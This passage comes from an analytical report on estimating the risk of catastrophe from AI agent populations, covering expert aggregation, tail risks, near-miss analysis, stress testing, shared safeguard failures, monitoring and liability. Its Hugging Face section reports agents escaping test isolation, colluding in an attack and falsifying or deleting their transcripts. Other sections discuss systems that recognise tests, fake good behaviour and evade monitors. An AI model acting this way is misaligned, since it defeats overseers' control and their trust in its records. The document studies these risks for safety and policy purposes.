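Until the evidence resolves the disagreement, someone has to choose how to combine the estimates, and that choice can decide the verdict. Suppose nine experts think the hazard in our example is 0.1% and a tenth thinks it is 10%. The mean is 1.09%, so society should stop the population, but if we use the median of 0.1%, society should let it continue. One expert can determine the mean's verdict by exaggerating, while the median ignores that expert even if they are the only one who has studied the danger. The mean is the better choice if we think each expert is equally likely to be exactly right, because it then equals the overall probability of a loss. If some experts have better evidence, their estimates should have more weight, and the number of people who hold each opinion matters less.

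### Very small chances of vast losses

Averaging becomes unstable when nobody can put a limit on the loss. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a catastrophe in the worked example costs 400 units, a 9% chance that it costs 4,000, a 0.9% chance that it costs 40,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 360 units to the average, so the average is infinite. If we cap losses at 4,000 units and give that figure the remaining 10% probability, the average loss is 760 and the population is worth running for three years instead of seven. With a cap of 40,000, the average is 1,120 and two years is best. We would have to choose the cap without any experience of losses that large.

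The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change, which he set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future. Let *Y* be the logarithm of future consumption compared with today's, and let η be the curvature of utility, as in Jones's models. Leaving aside ordinary discounting, the value of the extra unit is

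E[e^(−η*Y*)]

An extra unit is worth most when *Y* is very negative, because people then have almost nothing. If *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and variance σ², the expected value of an extra unit is finite, at e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2). But people don't know the variance and have to estimate it from limited data. Once this uncertainty is included, *Y* follows a Student's t-distribution, which gives more probability to extreme results. The chance of a very large fall in *Y* then shrinks only as a power of the fall's size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The expected value is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations.

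Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to protect the future. Weitzman instead took it as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on an arbitrary limit the analyst puts on the worst losses.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of extreme losses decline slowly enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, yet people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits.

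Nordhaus's reply is convincing against giving extinction an infinite value, but results can still depend heavily on which finite value is chosen. Growiec and Prettner's strict limit on acceptable risk, for example, came mostly from the value they placed on life. An analyst of AI risk can avoid the dismal theorem by choosing a finite value for extinction and still have no strong evidence for that value.

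A simpler proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. Current estimates of AI catastrophe are above that limit when expressed as yearly probabilities. Even in the Forecasting Research Institute's slow case, the median estimate of 2% by 2100 is nearly three in 10,000 a year. But the monthly probability is below the limit, so the rule is a poor guide because it can ignore the same danger when we divide it into shorter periods.

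Dividing the danger between firms causes the same problem, and AI populations typically have many owners. Suppose 100,000 firms run the population in the worked example, and each adds one in ten million to this year's hazard. Together they add about 1%, so the expected loss is 4 units and the gain is only 3. If every firm ignores probabilities below one in a million, each treats its own contribution as zero and they all continue.

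In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas show a more basic problem than where to draw the line. They imagine someone repeatedly swapping a prize for one that is far larger and only slightly less likely. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the person has given up an almost certain benefit for a negligible chance of an enormous one.

The same argument works for losses. We start with a 1% chance of losing 400 units, and at each step we multiply the loss by ten and reduce its probability by a thousandth of its current value. Each step seems to make things worse. The probability first falls below one in a million at step 9,206. If we ignore probabilities that small, this step turns the worst option so far into a harmless one, even though the loss became ten times as large and hardly less likely.

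Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive results. Reckless theories rank tiny chances of enormous prizes above excellent near-certainties. Timid theories sometimes rank an enormous prize below a far smaller one that is only slightly more probable. The remaining theories imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Maximising expected total welfare is reckless if welfare has no limit. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so an operator should make large sacrifices for barely measurable improvements in safety. The same reasoning can also favour taking risks, because someone might claim that an AI population has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making 10¹⁶ additional lives possible, and this is no easier to disprove than the corresponding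 claim about danger. Weitzman's argument supports only caution because a curvature above 1 limits the value of gains but not how bad losses can be.

None of this settles how to treat tiny probabilities, but most disputes about AI populations do not depend on them. People who disagree about whether the hazard is 0.2% or 2% are disagreeing about an ordinary risk. The unresolved problem is the size of the loss, so analysts should report the maximum loss they assume alongside their result, with results for other plausible maximums.

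### When precaution differs from expected welfare

An expected welfare calculation should include the chance that our best guess about the hazard is wrong, although supporters of precaution often criticise it for relying on that guess alone. If we think there is a 90% chance that the hazard is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, our best guess is 0.1% but the overall hazard is 1.09%. Expected welfare is then already enough reason to stop the population.

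Uncertainty can also make it worthwhile to wait. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the hazard is 0.1% a year and a 20% chance that it is 2%. Once launched, the population will run for ten years and nobody can stop it. The expected total from launching now is about +12 units. If a year of study would reveal the true hazard, people could wait and then run the population for the remaining nine years only if the hazard was 0.1%. The expected total would then be about +19 units, even with a year of gains lost, so the delay is justified without a special precautionary rule.

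A precautionary rule gives a different answer when the average hazard is acceptable but the highest plausible one is not. If we have to decide about a single year and can't learn anything first, the average hazard in this example is 0.48% and the population is worth about +1.1 units. The precautionary rule uses the highest plausible hazard, 2%, which makes the population worth −5 units. It therefore forbids the population, even if everyone accepts the 80% and 20% figures and wants the year's gain.

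The rule is easier to defend when people can't agree on how likely each hazard is, because there is then no overall hazard to calculate. Hayashi and Lombardi develop rules of this kind. In one, society evaluates each option using the least favourable probabilities within a range that depends on people's beliefs. Society can be at most as cautious as its most pessimistic member. If the range in the worked example ran from 0.14% to 1.05% a year, like the estimates above, the midpoint would give a gain of about 0.6 units this year, and the top of the range would give a loss of 1.2.

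The result then depends heavily on who counts as a member. If the person whose estimate is 99.9% is included, society will hardly ever allow an AI population, whatever everyone else thinks. So the rule still faces the problem of weighting experts, because it gives all the weight to the most pessimistic expert who qualifies, and people will argue about who qualifies.

The rule must also apply the same probabilities to everyone. One of Hayashi and Lombardi's other rules can judge each person's prospect by the probabilities that are worst for that person. In the version of the investors' deployment that gives each group 1 unit, each group's expected loss is 5 units if society gives a rise in interest rates a 20% chance when it considers A and an 80% chance when it considers B. That rule would then reject a deployment that is certain to leave the two groups 2 units better off in total. Society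 would accept the deployment if it used one set of probabilities for both groups and weighted their welfare equally.

A worst-case rule also helps little if the alternative is dangerous. If hospitals and power grids already depend on an AI population, shutting it down could itself cause a catastrophe. Officials would then need to compare the highest plausible hazard of continuing with the highest plausible hazard of stopping, and there may be no good evidence for either.

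## Estimating the danger before a loss occurs

Officials can't wait for data from a catastrophe before comparing the danger of running an AI population with the danger of stopping it. Other industries have the same problem, so nuclear engineers study near misses and bank supervisors simulate crises. People have begun to apply similar methods to AI, and they are also trying to find shared weaknesses and make firms pay for the risks they create.

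### Near misses in nuclear power

Serious damage to a reactor's core is too rare for regulators to estimate its probability by counting accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore examines smaller events that could have led to such damage. It began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

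The analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. If a fault temporarily weakened a plant's defences, they calculate how much it raised that probability. On 5 October 2024, for example, a pressure-relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open from its control-room switch. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, put the increase at three in a million.

According to Reyes, in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event at a nuclear plant counts as a precursor if the estimated probability that it leads to core damage is at least one in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a precursor significant if that probability is at least one in 1,000. US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied 24 as potential precursors, according to Hunter (2025) in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program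 2024 Annual Report*.

The same method could provide evidence about an AI population sooner. Suppose agents get past a safeguard 50 times in a year, and each episode has a one in 5,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. The annual hazard is then about 1%, above the worked example's break-even point of 0.75%. This estimate uses one year of data, whereas ruling out a hazard at the break-even point would take about 400 years without a loss.

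The weak part of this estimate is the one-in-5,000 figure. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the hazard is 0.5% and the population is worth running. Nuclear analysts can calculate such figures from detailed models of how each plant's pumps, valves and power supplies can fail, but nobody has a comparable model of thousands of AI agents that belong to different firms.

The programme also measures risk mainly for all plants together, as the National Academy of Engineering notes, so one plant can be dangerous even when the overall figure is good. An accident with no lesser failure before it leaves no near misses to study.

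### The Hugging Face attack as a near miss

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Cotra helped investigate the incident for the research organisation METR.

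The losses were small compared with the scale of the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says its own services and customer data were unaffected.

A nuclear analyst would ask what else had to go wrong for this to become a catastrophe. As a rough sketch, three more things were necessary:

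1. The agents would have had to pursue something much more harmful than answers to their test.
2. Nobody would have stopped them in time.
3. The damage would have had to be very large and impossible to repair.

If each of the three remaining steps had a one in ten chance of happening, given the ones before it, the attack had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. That would make it a significant precursor on the nuclear scale. If each step had a one in 100 chance, the attack had a one in a million chance of becoming a catastrophe and would only just count as a precursor. We can't tell from the facts of the case which estimate is closer.

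OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July led its staff to uncover the agents' activity, days after the main attack. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

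People can learn much more about the danger if they notice near misses. Suppose an observer thinks a population is equally likely to be safe, with an average of one near miss every ten years, or dangerous, with an average of one a year. If exactly one near miss happens in the first year, the chance that the population is dangerous rises from 50% to 80%. If none happens, it falls to 29%. Both changes are much larger than the fall from 50% to 45% after 20 years without a catastrophe in the earlier example. But if people notice only one near miss in ten, a year with no reported near misses lowers the chance only to 48%.

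Records of AI near misses are far less complete than records of nuclear ones. OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also found ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, as TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports.

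Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, and was surprised by the scale of the attack. If a specialist could be so wrong about an event that had already happened, we should not trust anyone's estimate of how it might have continued very much. Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. If that is right, people can't count on seeing many near misses before a serious loss.

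### Putting the population under stress

People can create difficult conditions on purpose instead of waiting for near misses. Bank supervisors do this with stress tests, which simulate a severe recession or market crash and check whether a bank would survive it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, recommend adapting stress tests to AI agents. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

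Reverse stress testing starts by assuming that an institution has failed, then looks for conditions that could have caused the failure. This suits AI populations because nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. For example, if a loss of 400 units would require half of all agents to fail within an hour, testers would look for things that could cause this, such as a faulty update to a model the agents share.

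A stress test can show how large a loss would be. Nagaraj and Lee cite an analysis of the US wholesale payment system by Eisenbach and colleagues, in which an attack on the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value. This result is useful even if nobody knows how likely the attack is. If a test showed that safeguards would limit the loss in the worked example to 100 units, the break-even hazard would rise from 0.75% to 3%.

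To estimate the hazard, we also need to know how often the stressful conditions occur, which Ross and colleagues' test with misleading commentary did not measure. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only during a market shock, and there is a 10% chance of a shock each year. The annual hazard is below 0.75% if the chance of a catastrophe during a shock is below 7.5%. By the 95% convention used earlier, 39 simulated shocks without a catastrophe would rule out a chance higher than 7.5%. Running them might take days, but the result assumes that the simulations are realistic and vary enough to count as 39 separate tests.

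Testing AI systems raises problems that bank supervisors do not have. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A test can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. Better isolation makes testing safer, but it also removes the connections to other systems through which a failure might spread.

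### Safeguards that fail together

A population might pass every test because several safeguards protect it, so it matters whether one problem could defeat them all. To examine this, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judge whether each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions.

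Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system, or from a less capable supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. The table gives Dung and Mai's judgements of these five techniques.

| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weaker supervisor | Debate | Representation engineering |
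|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training produces broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
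| Systems generalise dangerously from safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI feedback and supervision by a weaker system have exactly the same weaknesses, so using both adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition threatens both. Dung and Mai note that nobody has yet combined debate with the usual way of training the most capable models.

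Even a partly shared weakness can make two safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose each fails half the time under a condition that has a 5% chance of occurring, and 1% of the time otherwise. Each then fails about 3.5% of the time overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 0.12% of the time, but the true figure is about 1.26%, more than ten times as high.

Dung and Mai do not estimate how likely the conditions are or how often the techniques would fail under them, so their analysis can't be used to calculate a hazard. They call it exploratory, and parts of it are inconsistent. In their table, they rule out faked good behaviour and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, a technique in which a person splits a task among weaker AI systems. But in their discussion, they say the systems may be prone to both.

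### A formula for expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee do offer a formula for the expected harm from an agent. It adapts the one banks use to calculate expected losses on loans:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius of an action is how much it can reach, such as the number of accounts an agent can change. If an agent takes *T* independent steps and each has a chance *h* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody detects and repairs it in time.

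For example, if an agent takes 100 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 9.5%. Suppose such an action would harm each affected person by 5 units, with a 40% chance that someone detects and repairs the harm. The expected severity is then 3 units per person. If the action affects 20 people, the expected harm is about 5.7 units.

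Multiplying the averages of the three factors underestimates the expected loss if the factors rise together, even if each average is exact. For example, an attacker may make a harmful action more likely, hide it from the people who could repair it, and give the agent access to more accounts. In one simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1% of losses.

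When many agents use the same model, it becomes a more attractive target for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, because a single attack affects more agents. Under Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions, doubling the number of agents doubles both the probability that someone attacks the shared model and the total loss from an attack. The expected loss therefore quadruples, until the probability reaches its limit. The hazard would then rise as the population grew, even if no agent became less reliable.

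Past attacks are also a poor guide to the danger. Most attackers want money and choose smaller, easier targets, so a long history of losses that firms could absorb is weak evidence about an attacker who wants to bring down the whole system.

### When better detection hides the danger

Monitoring may not give better estimates of the danger, because a clever attacker can avoid the places people watch. Nagaraj and Lee prove a result about an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between two routes. Defenders can watch only one of the routes, and the more they spend on detection, the less harm the attacker can do there.

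If the harm on each route is proportional to the square root of the attacker's effort, and both routes are equally productive when nobody is watching, the model gives these results. The units of harm are arbitrary.

| Spending on detection | Attacker's effort on the hidden route | Harm on the watched route | Harm on the hidden route | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
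| 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Harm on the hidden route has risen by about 40%, but someone who saw only the watched route would think that defenders had almost eliminated the danger. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection "manages the body" of the loss distribution but "feeds the tail".

The total in the table still falls, however, so detection is worthwhile if both kinds of harm are equally bad. Increasing the spending from 0 to 1 makes things worse only if a unit of hidden harm is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a unit of visible harm, which could be the case if the hidden harm is irreversible, as it is in the model. The result also depends on an opponent who responds to monitoring. Ordinary software faults do not move to a different route in response to monitoring, so detecting them gives a more accurate picture of the danger.

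Since monitoring can't reverse some harms, Nagaraj and Lee recommend preventing them in advance, for example by never giving an agent permission to make certain payments. This reduces the danger without requiring a precise estimate of it, but it also stops agents from doing useful work that needs those permissions.

### Making firms pay for the danger

AI firms usually know more about their systems than regulators do. One way to use that knowledge is liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in 1984. Liability works well when firms understand their risks better than the government does, and it avoids the cost of regulating firms that never cause harm. Regulation works better when firms could not afford to pay for the harm or would probably not be sued.

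The worked example shows how a firm's limited ability to pay can lead it to take too much risk. Suppose one firm runs the population, receives all the gains, and has only 50 units to pay victims. A catastrophe would cost the firm at most 50 units but cost others 400. The firm would keep running the population until the hazard passed 6%, after year 60, although people would be better off if it stopped after year 7. It would also wait until year 21 to use the safeguard that costs 1 unit a year, although it should start in year 3.

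Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem and give the public an estimate of the danger. An insurer that charged 1.2 units a year to cover a loss of 400 would presumably think the hazard was no more than 0.3% a year. But insurers rely on customers not all claiming at once. Insurance prices are least informative about the dangers that matter most here, because a shared failure could bankrupt the insurer and no payment could compensate people for extinction.

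The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts could use smaller cases to make firms pay for uninsurable risks. If an AI system caused modest harm in a way that suggested it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. This would give the firm a reason to reduce that danger before a catastrophe made it impossible to collect damages.

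Suppose a firm's system creates an uninsurable expected loss of 3 units a year and causes five small accidents a year, each costing 0.1 units. If a court added 0.6 units to the damages for each accident, the firm would pay for the whole expected loss. If there were only one such accident every ten years, the court would have to add 30 units, or 300 times the harm the accident caused. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be constitutional, so American courts could probably charge only a small part of that amount.

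A more basic objection is that the court needs to know the expected loss to set the right amount. The proposal gives firms a reason to act on what they know about the danger, but it doesn't give the court an estimate of that danger. It could also encourage firms to hide small accidents, or to prevent them without making a catastrophe less likely. The Hugging Face attack would be an obvious test case because the known losses were modest, but the estimates above would justify anything from a trivial penalty to an enormous one.

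Liability might still help with harm that spreads between firms. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, a firm guards against dangers that could come back to it but ignores the harm it passes on to others. If it can spread a failure to ten other firms, with a weight of 0.1 on each link, it takes only half the precautions that would be best for everyone. Making the firm pay for its neighbours' losses would correct this, if the neighbours could trace the failure back to it.

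### How far the estimates could be wrong

Evidence about interactions between agents is especially thin. An international group of scientists, companies and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss the safety of AI agents. The group found that some practices, such as limiting each agent's permissions, were fairly well developed, but methods for preventing failures among many agents were much less mature. Companies are also reluctant to share commercially sensitive systems, which makes it harder to test different firms' agents together.

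Combining the earlier estimates gives a sense of the remaining uncertainty. If events like the Hugging Face attack happen once a year and each has a one in a million chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly hazard is 0.0001%. If they happen ten times a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance, the hazard is about 1%, or 10,000 times as high. With a possible loss of 400 units, the expected yearly loss is 0.0004 units in the first case and 4 in the second, compared with a gain of 3. The true hazard could lie outside this range, and the size of the loss is uncertain too.

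It may be easier to find out whether the hazard is rising than how high it is. If we overestimate the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe by the same factor every year, we can still compare the years correctly. In the worked example, the hazard doubles between year 10 and year 20. If near misses rose in proportion, from 50 to 100, the increase would be too large to attribute to chance. An increase from 50 to 55 between years 10 and 11 could be due to chance.

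For the number of near misses to track the hazard, firms would have to report them in the same way throughout, because an increase could otherwise come from better reporting. The chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe would also have to stay roughly constant, which is doubtful if agents are becoming more capable. If that chance grew, the hazard could rise while the number of near misses stayed the same or even fell.
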